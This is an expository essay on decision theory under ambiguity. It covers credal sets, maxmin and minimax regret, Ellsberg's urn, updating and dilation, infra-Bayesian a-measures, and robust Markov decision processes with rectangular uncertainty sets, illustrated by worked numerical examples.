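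The philosopher Isaac Levi came to the idea of using a set of probabilities from the theory of knowledge in the 1970s. He argued that when the evidence does not single out one distribution, an agent should suspend judgement among all the distributions the evidence permits. The word "credal" in "credal set" comes from his work.

Neither Walley nor Levi thought that holding a set of probabilities commits the agent to maxmin. In Walley's account, the agent prefers one option to another only if the lower expectation of the difference is positive. The lower expectation is −0.1 for the uncertain arm minus the safe arm and −0.2 for the safe arm minus the uncertain arm, so the agent has no preference. Levi allowed any option that is best under some distribution in the set, which here means either arm, and then let the agent break the tie by comparing worst cases, which favors the safe arm.

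### Four rules for the two-arm example

If the agent pulls the uncertain arm with probability $q$, its expected reward is $0.5+q(p-0.5)$. In the worst case, $p=0.4$, this is $0.5-0.1q$. The maxmin agent therefore sets $q$ to 0 and takes the safe arm, whose expected reward is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the uncertain arm in the worst case.

One objection to this rule is that it ignores every model except the worst. Suppose $p$ could be anything from 0.499 to 1. The maxmin agent still pulls the safe arm, and passes up a possible gain of 0.5 to avoid a possible loss of 0.001. The agent can reduce this problem by excluding from $C$ the models it does not take seriously, but this is a coarse way of weighing models, because it can only include or exclude each one.

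In 1951, Savage proposed a different rule, minimax regret. Regret is the expected reward lost by not making the best choice for the true $p$, and the rule minimizes the largest possible regret. The regret is $0.1q$ if $p = 0.4$ and $0.2(1-q)$ if $p = 0.7$. The largest regret always occurs at one of these two extremes, so it is smallest when the two regrets are equal, at $q = 2/3$, where it is about 0.067. Playing only one arm gives a largest regret of 0.1 ($q = 1$) or 0.2 ($q = 0$).

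The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases, with a weight $\lambda$ on the best. The uncertain arm then scores $0.4+0.3\lambda$, so the agent pulls it if $\lambda$ is above 1/3, but the problem doesn't determine $\lambda$.

| Rule | $p$ between 0.4 and 0.7 | $p$ between 0.499 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | safe arm | safe arm |
| Minimax regret | uncertain arm with probability 0.67 | uncertain arm with probability 0.998 |
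| Hurwicz, $\lambda = 0.2$ | safe arm (0.46 against 0.5) | uncertain arm (0.60 against 0.5) |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | uncertain arm (0.55 against 0.5) | uncertain arm (0.75 against 0.5) |

On these numbers, minimax regret looks like the most sensible of the rules that use no prior. Its weakness is that the choice between two options can depend on a third that the agent never takes. Suppose we add an arm whose probability of paying falls steadily from 0.65 at $p = 0.4$ to 0 at $p = 0.7$. The safe arm now has a regret of 0.15 at $p = 0.4$, where it had none before. To minimise its largest regret, the agent pulls the uncertain arm with probability 1/6 instead of 2/3, and it never pulls the new arm. Most economists regard this kind of dependence as a sign of incoherence. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, defends it by arguing that robustness is a property of choosing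 an option from a particular menu, not of the option alone, so a different menu can properly lead to a different choice.

Nehring also argues against Hurwicz-style optimism with a version of Pascal's wager that has many jealous gods. A believer gets 9 if their god exists, −11 if a different one does, and −1 if there is none. A secular life gives −10 if any god exists and 0 otherwise. For any $\lambda$ above 0.1, every faith scores higher than a secular life, and since all faiths score the same, the agent might as well pick one at random. But with more than 20 faiths, a random pick has a lower expected payoff than a secular life whether or not there is a god. Each faith scores well only because the agent gives weight $\lambda$ to that faith's god existing, and it cannot consistently give that much weight to every god at once. Maxmin chooses the secular life because its worst case is −10, while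 the worst case of every faith is −11.

### Is the set as arbitrary as a prior?

A Bayesian can make the same charge of arbitrariness against the interval from 0.4 to 0.7. A small change in the lower end can reverse a maxmin agent's choice. The agent pulls the safe arm if the lower end is 0.49 and the uncertain arm if it is 0.51. The same change moves the mean of a uniform prior on the interval only from 0.595 to 0.605.

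In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) reply that an agent without information can only choose a prior arbitrarily, and that admitting this is more rational than pretending otherwise. They see rationality as a compromise between making coherent choices and making choices the agent can justify. This is a fair argument for using a set of probabilities instead of a single number, since "at least 0.4" is a weaker claim than "0.55", but it does not establish where the set should end. The objection is weak when something outside the agent supplies the limits, such as the number of balls in Ellsberg's urn or a manufacturer's tolerance for a machine part. It is much stronger when a designer picks the limits by intuition.

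Gilboa and Schmeidler allow two readings of the set $C$. It may be the set of distributions that a statistical problem leaves open, in which case their axioms support Wald's minimax criterion. Or it may be whatever set reproduces the agent's preferences. On the second reading, the set could be wide because the agent has poor information or because the agent is timid, and the agent's choices do not reveal which.

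### The smooth ambiguity model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, set out to separate the two. Their agent has a probability distribution $\mu$ over the distributions $P$ that it considers relevant, and it values an act at

$$V(f)=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\Big[\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]\big)\Big]$$

The agent first computes the expected utility of the act under each $P$. It then applies an increasing function $\varphi$ to each result and averages the transformed values over $\mu$. Here $\mu$ represents the agent's information and $\varphi$ its attitude to ambiguity. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the two averages reduce to a single average and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. If $\varphi$ is concave (it rises less and less steeply), the agent dislikes variation in expected utility from one $P$ to another, much as a risk-averse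 person dislikes variation in wealth.

Suppose $\mu$ gives equal weight to an urn with no black balls and an urn with 60. Bet B wins with probability 0 or 2/3, and bet A always wins with probability 1/3. Their average probabilities are equal, so an agent with a concave $\varphi$ prefers A. Bet C wins with probability 1 or 1/3, and bet D always wins with probability 2/3, so the agent prefers D. These are Ellsberg's choices, and the agent makes them by weighing both urns rather than considering only the worst case.

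In the two-arm example, let $\mu$ be uniform over the interval for $p$, and let $\varphi(x)=-e^{-\alpha x}/\alpha$, the form that Klibanoff and colleagues derive for constant ambiguity aversion. The table gives the known success rate that the agent would find as good as the uncertain arm.

| Ambiguity aversion $\alpha$ | Equivalent known rate | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 (Bayesian) | 0.550 | uncertain arm |
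| 5 | 0.532 | uncertain arm |
| 20 | 0.490 | safe arm |
| 100 | 0.434 | safe arm |
| without limit (maxmin) | 0.400 | safe arm |

The agent switches arms at an $\alpha$ of about 15. Hansen and Sargent show that the same exponential formula results if the agent guards against every prior but penalises those far from a baseline, an idea from robust control.

The separation is useful to economists. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of an employer and a worker who have the same information about output but differ in how much they dislike ambiguity. With maxmin, nobody knows how to change the worker's set so that it reflects only the difference in attitude. However, the separation again requires a distribution over models, $\mu$, and an agent that could not justify a prior over $p$ is no better able to justify $\mu$. Someone who uses sets of probabilities because of ignorance therefore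 has little reason to accept the smooth model, which suits someone who has a prior but does not fully trust it.

A more technical worry is how anyone could learn what $\mu$ is. The original axioms refer to bets on which distribution is right, and often nobody could settle such a bet. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the formula from preferences over ordinary acts. They focus on an agent that believes enough data would reveal the true distribution, so their version covers ambiguity only in the economists' narrower sense.

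### Are Ellsberg's choices mistakes?

All these theories treat Ellsberg's choices as reasonable. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, think the choices are errors. In ordinary life, people who offer bets often know more than those who take them, or can influence the odds, as with horse races and used cars, so avoiding bets with unknown odds is a good habit. Subjects carry this habit into urn experiments, where it does not apply because nobody is manipulating anything.

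Their most striking evidence is a 2007 experiment by the economist Yoram Halevy, which also tested whether subjects valued a lottery whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries consistently with multiplying out the stated odds. Among those who did, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of the others were averse to it. This is a problem for the view that ambiguity aversion is a considered response to ignorance, because subjects were told all the odds in the compound lottery. However, only about one subject in six valued it consistently with those odds, so the 96% describes a small group. The correlation also doesn't show that bad arithmetic causes ambiguity aversion, since both could come from a general unease with uncertainty in two stages.

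Al-Najjar and Weinstein propose a test of rationality that presupposes no axioms, under which a choice is rational if the person would stand by it after hearing a full analysis. People who rank an event as less likely than one of its parts tend to be embarrassed when someone explains the error. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts the test but denies that Ellsberg's choices fail it. Someone who still wants bets A and D after hearing the whole argument has passed, and "no fundamental canon of rationality" obliges this person to feel embarrassed. Nehring concedes more to the critics. He agrees that the theories permit Ellsberg's choices but do not show that a lack of information calls for them. He would start from incomplete preferences, as Walley did, an approach that Al-Najjar and Weinstein leave out of their critique, along with minimax regret.

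How cautious a learning agent should be depends largely on where the ambiguity comes from. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that caution is rational when another party knows more or can influence the odds, though they would analyse it with game theory rather than treat it as a matter of taste. A robust bandit is a game of this kind because it includes an adversary. Their argument is a reason not to be equally cautious about a $p$ that the agent has not measured and that nobody has an interest in lowering. They also object that an agent with Ellsberg's preferences may refuse free information or let money it has already spent affect its next choice. Whether it does so depends on how it updates its set of probabilities when it receives new information.

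## How to update a set of probabilities without reversing one's plans

A Bayesian agent is dynamically consistent, meaning that after an observation its plan provided for, it still wants to carry out the plan that was best beforehand. Suppose two plans differ only in what the agent does if it rains. Each plan's expected reward is the sum of a rain part and a dry part. The dry parts are equal, so the plan with the higher total also has the higher rain part. If it does rain, Bayes' rule divides both rain parts by the same probability, which leaves their order unchanged. A maxmin agent's values can't be separated into rain and dry parts in this way, because the worst distribution for a plan depends on the plan's rewards in both cases. The most natural way to update a set of probabilities can therefore make the agent reverse its plans.

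### The reversal on Ellsberg's urn

In a two-stage version of Ellsberg's urn, someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If it is yellow, the agent wins $100. Otherwise the agent bets on red or black, and wins $100 if the colour is right. Planning to bet on black is therefore equivalent to betting on "black or yellow", and planning to bet on red is equivalent to betting on "red or yellow". As before, 30 of the 90 balls are red, and the probability of black, $b$, can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

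The obvious update applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately, which gives these chances of winning:

| | Bet on black | Bet on red |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 2/3 | $1-b$ |
| Worst case | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| After "not yellow" | $b/(1/3+b)$ | $(1/3)/(1/3+b)$ |
| Worst case | 0 | 1/3 |

The agent plans to bet on black but switches to red on hearing "not yellow". Beforehand, the prize for yellow hedged the bet on black, because an urn with few black balls has many yellow ones. Once the update excludes yellow, that prize no longer offsets the risk that there are few black balls.

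A less pessimistic set has the same problem. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, work through an equivalent urn with $b$ between 1/4 and 5/12. Comparing worst cases, the agent prefers black beforehand, by 2/3 to 7/12, and red afterwards, by 4/9 to 3/7.

They also show that no update rule lets an agent make Ellsberg's choices, keep to its plans, and ignore the branches that the news has ruled out. If the game is changed so that a yellow ball pays nothing, someone with Ellsberg's preferences now plans to bet on red, which is worth 1/3 in the worst case, rather than black, which is worth 0. Once the agent hears "not yellow", the two games are identical. An agent that considers only what can still happen must then choose the same colour in both, so it must break its plan in one of them.

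The maximum-likelihood rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* derives from axioms, illustrates this. The agent keeps only the distributions that made the observation most probable. "Not yellow" is most probable when $b=2/3$, so black now has probability 2/3 and red 1/3, and the agent sticks to its plan in the original game. In the game where yellow pays nothing, however, it planned to bet on red but now bets on black.

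Hill (2020) argues that economists have misstated dynamic consistency and that a better formulation removes the trade-off. Even if this is right, an agent that switches to red in the original game ends up with a policy it valued at 1/3 when it could have had one it valued at 2/3.

### News that makes beliefs vaguer

Updating each distribution separately can also cause dilation, in which the agent's range of probabilities for an event becomes wider whatever it learns. Suppose the agent in the two-arm example holds a ticket on the uncertain arm, whose success rate $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.7. The ticket pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads and the next pull succeeds, or if the coin lands tails and the pull fails. Before the toss, the chance of a payment is $\tfrac12 p+\tfrac12(1-p)=\tfrac12$ for every $p$. After heads it is between 0.4 and 0.7, and after tails it is between 0.3 and 0.6.

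A maxmin agent would refuse to sell this ticket for 0.45 before the toss. After seeing the toss, it would sell at that price whichever way the coin landed, because the ticket's worst-case value is now 0.4 or 0.3, and it would be 0.05 worse off for having looked.

*Constriction for Sets of Probabilities* (Caprio and Seidenfeld, 2023) gives a more extreme case. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the tosses may be linked in some unknown way. Let $x$ be the probability that both land heads, which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The second toss then lands heads with probability $2x$ if the first did, and $1-2x$ if it did not. Both expressions range from 0 to 1, so whichever way the first toss lands, the agent's probability of heads on the second widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Caprio and Seidenfeld also prove that if an experiment has finitely many possible results, this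 kind of updating cannot narrow the range for an event under all of them.

Philosophers disagree about whether dilation is a defect. Roger White argued that an agent that knows its belief will be vague tomorrow, whatever it learns, should already hold that vague belief today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* replies that two sets of probabilities can give an event the same range and still be different beliefs. The ticket supports this reply. The agent learns nothing about the arm from the toss, but it does learn whether a high $p$ is good for it (after heads) or bad for it (after tails).

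That is a reasonable defence of the belief, but it does not justify selling at 0.45. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never lowers expected reward for an agent with a single probability distribution. Because of dilation, this result can fail for an agent with a set of distributions. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) adds that choosing an update rule also means choosing an assumption about how information went missing. For example, an announcer might say "not yellow" of every red ball but of only half the black ones, and "not red" of the rest. Hearing "not yellow" would then double the odds of red against black, but an agent that only ruled out yellow would miss this.

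### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, keep dynamic consistency and let the agent ignore ruled-out branches, so they have to give up Ellsberg's choices. They require the set of distributions to be rectangular. For a single announcement of whether $E$ is true, this means that for any distributions $P$, $Q$ and $R$ in the set, the set also contains

$$P(E)\,Q(\cdot\mid E)+P(\text{not }E)\,R(\cdot\mid\text{not }E)$$

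In other words, the agent can take the probability of the news from one distribution and the probabilities of what follows from two others. Epstein and Schneider prove that, under standard conditions, a maxmin agent is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule.

The urn's set is not rectangular. If $b=2/3$, the ball is certain not to be yellow, and if $b=0$, a ball that is not yellow is certain to be red. Combining the first distribution's probability of "not yellow" with the second's conditional probability of red gives a distribution in which the ball is certainly red, although the agent knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are red. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original one lets the probability of red range from 1/9 to 1. The worst-case probability is then 0 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow",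 so the agent plans from the start to bet on red and never changes its mind. However, it turns down a bet that it knows wins on 60 of the 90 balls.

Epstein and Schneider find the same change of ranking with a narrower set, and accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in the urn example. They point out that the enlarged set need not match what the agent considers possible, because it also reflects the agent's reasoning backwards from later choices. This answers the complaint that the agent believes something absurd about the urn, but the agent still takes the worse bet.

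In general, the agent must give up the benefit of hedges between steps. Suppose a bet in the two-arm example pays 0.5 if the first pull of the uncertain arm succeeds and another 0.5 if the second pull fails. If $p$ is fixed, the bet is worth exactly 0.5. A rectangular set also allows $p$ to be 0.4 on the first pull and 0.7 on the second, so the guaranteed value falls to 0.35. If an unknown process resets $p$ every round, 0.35 is the right value, and the agent loses nothing by using a rectangular set. Epstein and Schneider give a similar example of a natural use, a random walk in which the chance of an upward step lies in the same interval each time. A related condition on transition probabilities makes robust planning in Markov decision processes much easier.

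These restrictions also apply to more flexible models of ambiguity aversion. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) studies agents that compute today's value from tomorrow's values. Under the standard assumption that an agent never prefers worse outcomes, it shows that such an agent must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion, meaning that adding the same utility to every outcome does not change its attitude to ambiguity. The agent's preferences must also satisfy a generalized form of rectangularity. An agent that becomes less averse to ambiguity as it becomes better off therefore cannot plan this way.

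### Planning around a reversal, or ruling it out

An agent can also accept that it will change its mind and plan accordingly, treating its later self as another player whose moves it can predict. In the urn game, it predicts that it will bet on red after the announcement, so it values the game at 1/3 of the prize. If it could commit to black, the game would be worth 2/3. It would therefore pay up to $33 to commit to black, or to place its bet without hearing the announcement. A consistent agent would keep to its original plan without paying.

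The most direct remedy is to choose a whole policy in advance. The agent finds the policy with the best worst case over its original set of probabilities and then follows it. In the urn game, this means betting on black, which guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning. The agent cannot reverse its plan because it never evaluates its options again.

The practical difficulty is the number of policies. An agent that makes ten yes-or-no choices, each followed by a yes-or-no observation, can face 1,023 different situations even if we distinguish them only by what it has observed, so it has about $10^{308}$ deterministic policies. Backward induction avoids comparing them all by solving one situation at a time, but if the set of probabilities isn't rectangular, it may not find the policy that was best in advance.

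Hanany and Klibanoff get the same behaviour from an update rule. After the news, the agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, chosen so that its plan remains optimal. If $b$ ranges from 1/4 to 5/12, the agent could keep the distributions with $b\ge 1/3$ when yellow wins the prize, and those with $b\le 1/3$ when yellow pays nothing. Keeping only $b=1/3$ would work in both games. But when Hanany and Klibanoff add a third option that pays slightly more than half the prize on either red or black, no single updated set works for both games.

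The updated set therefore depends on the agent's earlier choice and on the other options it had. Two agents could start with the same set, see the same evidence, and finish with different sets. That is acceptable if the set is only a tool for choosing actions, but awkward for anyone who wants it to represent what the evidence supports.

### The infra-Bayesian rule

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the original plan by having the agent remember the value of the branches that an observation rules out. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy explain why a set of probability distributions is not enough for this. Bayes' rule rescales each distribution so that its probabilities sum to 1 again, which erases how much probability it had given the observation. It also discards the rewards in the branches that did not happen.

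Their replacement for a probability distribution is an a-measure, short for "affine measure". In the simple finite version that Aryal and colleagues use, it is a pair $(\lambda\mu,\beta)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda\ge 0$ is a scale and $\beta\ge 0$ is an offset. It gives a reward function $f$ the value

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+\beta$$

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that meets some technical conditions. The agent values $f$ at the lowest value any a-measure in the set gives it. The set is normalized so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1. An ordinary credal set corresponds to the case where every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

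Let $L$ equal 1 in the branches that fit the observation and 0 elsewhere, and let $g$ be the reward that the agent's policy earns in the other branches. The update is

$$(\lambda\mu,\ \beta)\ \longmapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ \beta+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big)$$

The first part keeps the surviving branches at their old weights. The second moves the value of the ruled-out branches into the offset. The agent then normalizes the set by applying the same shift and rescaling to all the a-measures, which cannot change how it ranks its options.

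In the urn game, count the $100 prize as a reward of 1. After "not yellow", the a-measure for a given $b$ has weight 1/3 on red, weight $b$ on black and an offset of $2/3-b$ for the yellow balls. The two bets are worth:

- Black: $b+(2/3-b)=2/3$ for every $b$.
- Red: $1/3+(2/3-b)=1-b$, which is 1/3 in the worst case.

These are the values from before the announcement, so the agent keeps its plan to bet on black. If yellow pays nothing, the offset is 0 and the agent bets on red, as planned. The rule works in general because each a-measure's unnormalized value after the update equals the whole policy's value under that a-measure before the update. With only one a-measure, the offset is the same for every option, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

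Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which the scale is the same in both possible environments, so the agent's choice depends on the offset. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, while after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Suppose the agent's policy is to say "tails" after tails, and the coin lands heads. Each answer earns 0 in one of the environments, and heads was equally likely in both, so the agent seems to have no reason to prefer either answer. But the offsets are 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. With these included, "heads" is worth at least 0.25 and "tails" at least 0.5, so the agent says "tails", as the best plan made in advance requires.

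Economists had a similar idea earlier. Pires describes a family of rules, which Gilboa and Schmeidler studied, in which the agent imagines receiving a fixed payment $h$ in the ruled-out branches and ranks its remaining options as it would have beforehand with that payment included. If $h$ is the best possible prize, this is the maximum-likelihood rule. That is why the maximum-likelihood rule preserved the plan when yellow won the prize but not when yellow paid nothing.

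A drawback of the infra-Bayesian rule is that events that did not happen continue to affect the agent's choices. Suppose a buyer offers 0.6 for the ticket in the dilation example, but only if the coin lands heads. After heads, the agent knows that the ticket pays with a probability $p$ between 0.4 and 0.7. A maxmin agent that updated each distribution separately would sell, since the ticket might be worth only 0.4. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses because keeping the ticket after either result has an expected value of 0.5 whatever $p$ is, while selling after heads and keeping it after tails has an expected value of $0.3+0.5(1-p)$, which is only 0.45 if $p=0.7$.

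A critic will say that the tails branch should not matter because the coin did not land tails. A defender can reply that an agent that sells has followed a policy with a worse guarantee. They disagree about whether to judge the agent by its whole policy or by its present situation, and we cannot settle that with the mathematics of updating.

### Does a fixed policy remove ambiguity aversion?

Some critics argue that once a maxmin agent commits to a whole policy, its aversion to ambiguity disappears and it effectively becomes a Bayesian. A theorem supports their argument by showing that, in finite problems where the agent can randomize, the policy with the best worst case is also optimal under some single distribution in the agent's credal set.

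But that distribution can change with the problem. If we raise the prize to $101 for the two of Ellsberg's original bets that most people reject, "black" and "red or yellow", a maxmin agent offered either pair alone still makes Ellsberg's choices. No single prior can support both choices, so in this case the aversion is real.

Now suppose a fair coin decides which pair the agent will face, and the agent commits to a choice for each before the toss. Ellsberg's choices have an expected payoff of $50. The opposite choices, "black" in one pair and "red or yellow" in the other, are worth

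$$\tfrac12\cdot 101\,b+\tfrac12\cdot 101\,(1-b)=50.50$$

dollars for every $b$. The two ambiguous bets hedge each other, so the agent takes the extra 50 cents and its aversion disappears. If some unknown process picks the pair instead, the opposite choices guarantee nothing, because the agent might face only the first pair when the urn has no black balls. Ellsberg's choices still guarantee about $33.

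Both sides are therefore right about some cases. To settle the dispute for a particular agent, we would need to know which future decisions its commitment covers and whether it has good grounds for assigning odds to them. We could then compute its best policy with and without the extra dollar and see whether that policy still avoids unknown odds.

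## Planning and learning in robust Markov decision processes

Choosing a whole policy in advance is practical only if the agent can avoid comparing every policy. In ordinary Markov decision processes, dynamic programming avoids this comparison by computing the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Robust Markov decision processes extend this method to sets of transition probabilities, but the extension works only for sets of a certain shape.

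### The robust problem

A robust Markov decision process has states, actions, rewards and a discount factor like any other, but in place of one table $P$ of transition probabilities it has a set $\mathcal P$ of possible tables. The agent chooses a policy $\pi$, and then an imaginary opponent, "nature", chooses the table in $\mathcal P$ that is worst for that policy. If $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected discounted reward, the agent's problem is

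$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ R(\pi,P)$$

Robust planning applies the maxmin rule to whole policies. Designers usually estimate a nominal model $\hat P$ from data and let $\mathcal P$ contain every table within some distance of it. Choosing that distance is a separate problem. If the set contains the true table with probability 95%, with at least that probability, the robust policy's expected reward is no lower than its computed worst case.

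In the two-arm example, the agent pulls the safe arm forever, which at $\gamma=0.9$ is worth $0.5/(1-0.9)=5$. A policy that remembers past rewards cannot guarantee more, because nature can set $p=0.4$, and then no policy is worth more than 5. A robust planner therefore never tests the uncertain arm. It treats the uncertainty set as fixed, so any learning has to happen before planning or between plans.

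### Why the general problem is hard

In an ordinary decision process, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. Grand-Clément shows with a small example that a robust process may have no such policy. From a start state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise, while action 2 leads to the good state with probability $1-p$. Both states lead back to the start, and the only reward is 1, received in the good state. An agent that reached the good state every time would get a discounted return of $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, or about 4.74 at $\gamma=0.9$.

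Suppose nature can choose only $p=0$ or $p=1$. An agent without memory does best by choosing each action with probability 1/2. This takes it to the good state half the time for either $p$ and gives a value of 2.37. An agent with memory needs to randomize only on its first move, because the state it reaches reveals $p$. It then takes the right action on every later move, which guarantees a value of 4.29.

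Further trouble arises when the same unknown number affects two states. In a simplified version of another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability and makes one move. In A, its best action pays 1 with probability $1-p$. In B, it can decline to bet and get 0, or it can bet, winning 1 with probability $p$ and losing 1 otherwise. Nature can choose any $p$ from 0 to 1. Taken separately, each state has a guaranteed value of 0, since nature would set $p=1$ in A and $p=0$ in B. But nature has to choose one $p$ for both states, so a policy that bets half the time in B is worth

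$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14$$

for every $p$. State-by-state planning misses this hedge. An agent that finds itself in B and considers only the worst case from there will also want to drop its plan and decline, which is the same kind of reversal as on Ellsberg's urn.

Even finding the worst case of a fixed policy can be intractable. One proof turns a road map into a decision process in which the agent has no choices. Nature sets the probabilities of moving along each road. The probabilities of leaving each town must sum to 1, and so must the probabilities of entering it. The agent earns 1 whenever it is in the starting town, so the worst probabilities are those that keep it away. These send the agent on a round trip that visits every town once, if the map allows one. Computing the worst case would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether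 such a trip exists. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists widely regard as intractable.

### Rectangular sets and the robust Bellman equation

The road-map proof depends on a condition that links nature's choices in different towns. The problem is much easier without such links. A set $\mathcal P$ is s-rectangular if nature's choice of transition probabilities in one state does not restrict its choice in any other, and sa-rectangular if its choices for different actions in the same state are also independent. Epstein and Schneider's condition on sets of distributions is similar.

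If the set is s-rectangular and the agent's policy is fixed and stationary, nature faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its "action" in each state is a choice of transition probabilities, and its reward is minus the agent's. Standard algorithms can therefore find the worst case. If the set is also closed and convex, the agent has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and the best guaranteed values satisfy the robust Bellman equation:

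$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(s)}\ \min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\ \sum_a \pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the agent's mix of actions in state $s$, and $\mathcal P_s$ is the set of transition probabilities that nature can choose there.

To solve the equation, the agent starts with any guess for $v$, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as its next guess and repeats. Suppose two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state. For any fixed mix of actions and any fixed transition probabilities, the right-hand sides differ by at most $\gamma d$, because they average the guesses over the next states and multiply by $\gamma$. This bound holds for every choice the two players could make, so it still holds after taking the minimum and then the maximum. The solution stays the same when put into the right-hand side, so each round multiplies a guess's largest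 error by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.9$, 44 rounds bring the error below 1% of its original size.

This argument does not require rectangularity, so the procedure also converges for sets that are not rectangular. However, it lets nature choose separately in each state, so the value it gives may be too low. In the example with states A and B, it gives 0 instead of ¼. Grand-Clément proves that the equation gives the right value for every choice of rewards, starting probabilities and discount factor only if the smallest convex set that contains $\mathcal P$ is s-rectangular.

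The example with the good and bad states shows how much the type of rectangularity matters. Suppose nature can now choose any $p$ from 0 to 1. The single $p$ still links the two actions, so the set is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular. Mixing half and half still guarantees 2.37, but memory no longer helps, because nature can set $p=\tfrac12$, which makes the two actions identical and leaves the agent nothing to learn. If each action instead has its own probability of reaching the good state, nature can set both to 0.

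| What nature can choose | Best guarantee at $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|
| $p=0$ or $p=1$ | 4.29, with memory |
| Any $p$ from 0 to 1, shared by both actions | 2.37 |
| A separate probability for each action | 0 |

An agent that knows that one action succeeds exactly as often as the other fails would lose all its guaranteed reward by using an sa-rectangular set. The agent also cannot simply find nature's worst choice and plan as if it were true. At that choice, $p=\tfrac12$, every policy is worth 2.37, including "always take action 1", which is worth nothing if $p=0$. Only a policy that mixes the actions equally guarantees 2.37 for every $p$.

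### From 1973 to faster algorithms

Satia and Lave published an early study of decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities in 1973. Interest revived in 2005, when papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that dynamic programming works for sa-rectangular sets and that an optimal policy for them can be deterministic. Le Tallec's 2007 thesis and a 2013 paper by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, among other works, extended much of the theory to s-rectangular sets. Researchers have since applied robust decision processes to medical decisions, hospital management, energy systems and plans to disrupt nuclear weapons projects.

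Sa-rectangular sets remain popular partly because they are easy to compute with. The agent finds the worst case for each action separately and takes the action whose worst case is best. With an s-rectangular set, the agent may have to randomise, and each update requires solving a small game between the agent and nature.

*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) made these updates much faster for sets that limit, in each state, the total deviation from the nominal model across all actions. Suppose two actions each succeed with nominal probability 0.8. If both probabilities can be lower by 0.2, the agent can guarantee a success probability of only 0.6. If the two reductions can total at most 0.2, choosing each action with probability 0.5 guarantees 0.7.

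Ho and colleagues' method starts with a guess for the state's value and computes, for each action, the smallest deviation that would lower the action to that value. It then checks whether the total deviation fits the budget and adjusts the guess. In the example, lowering both actions to 0.7 takes a deviation of 0.1 for each, which uses up the budget exactly. They report that their algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary decision process.

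Some researchers have instead found nonrectangular uncertainty sets that are still tractable. In one model, a few underlying factors determine the transition probabilities in every state. This suits cases like the example with A and B, where one unknown quantity affects several states.

### Computing nature's worst choice

Each update requires finding how far nature can lower the average value of the next state. Suppose an action can lead to states worth 10, 6 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The nominal average is 8.4.

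The total-variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. The worst-case distribution within a distance $\delta$ of the nominal one is found by shifting $\delta$ of probability from the most valuable states to the least valuable. With $\delta=0.1$ the probabilities become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the average falls to 7.4.

With a KL ball, nature can choose any $P$ whose KL divergence from the nominal model, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)$, is at most $\delta$. Its best move is usually to multiply each nominal probability by $e^{-V(s')/\eta}$, where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, and rescale the results to sum to 1. A smaller $\eta$ shifts more weight to bad states. To find the minimum, the agent only has to search for the best value of the single number $\eta$, using a formula that Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably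 Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, give along with those for other kinds of ball:

$$\min_{P}\ \mathbb E_P[V]=\max_{\eta>0}\Big\{-\eta\log\sum_{s'}\hat P(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\eta}-\eta\delta\Big\}$$

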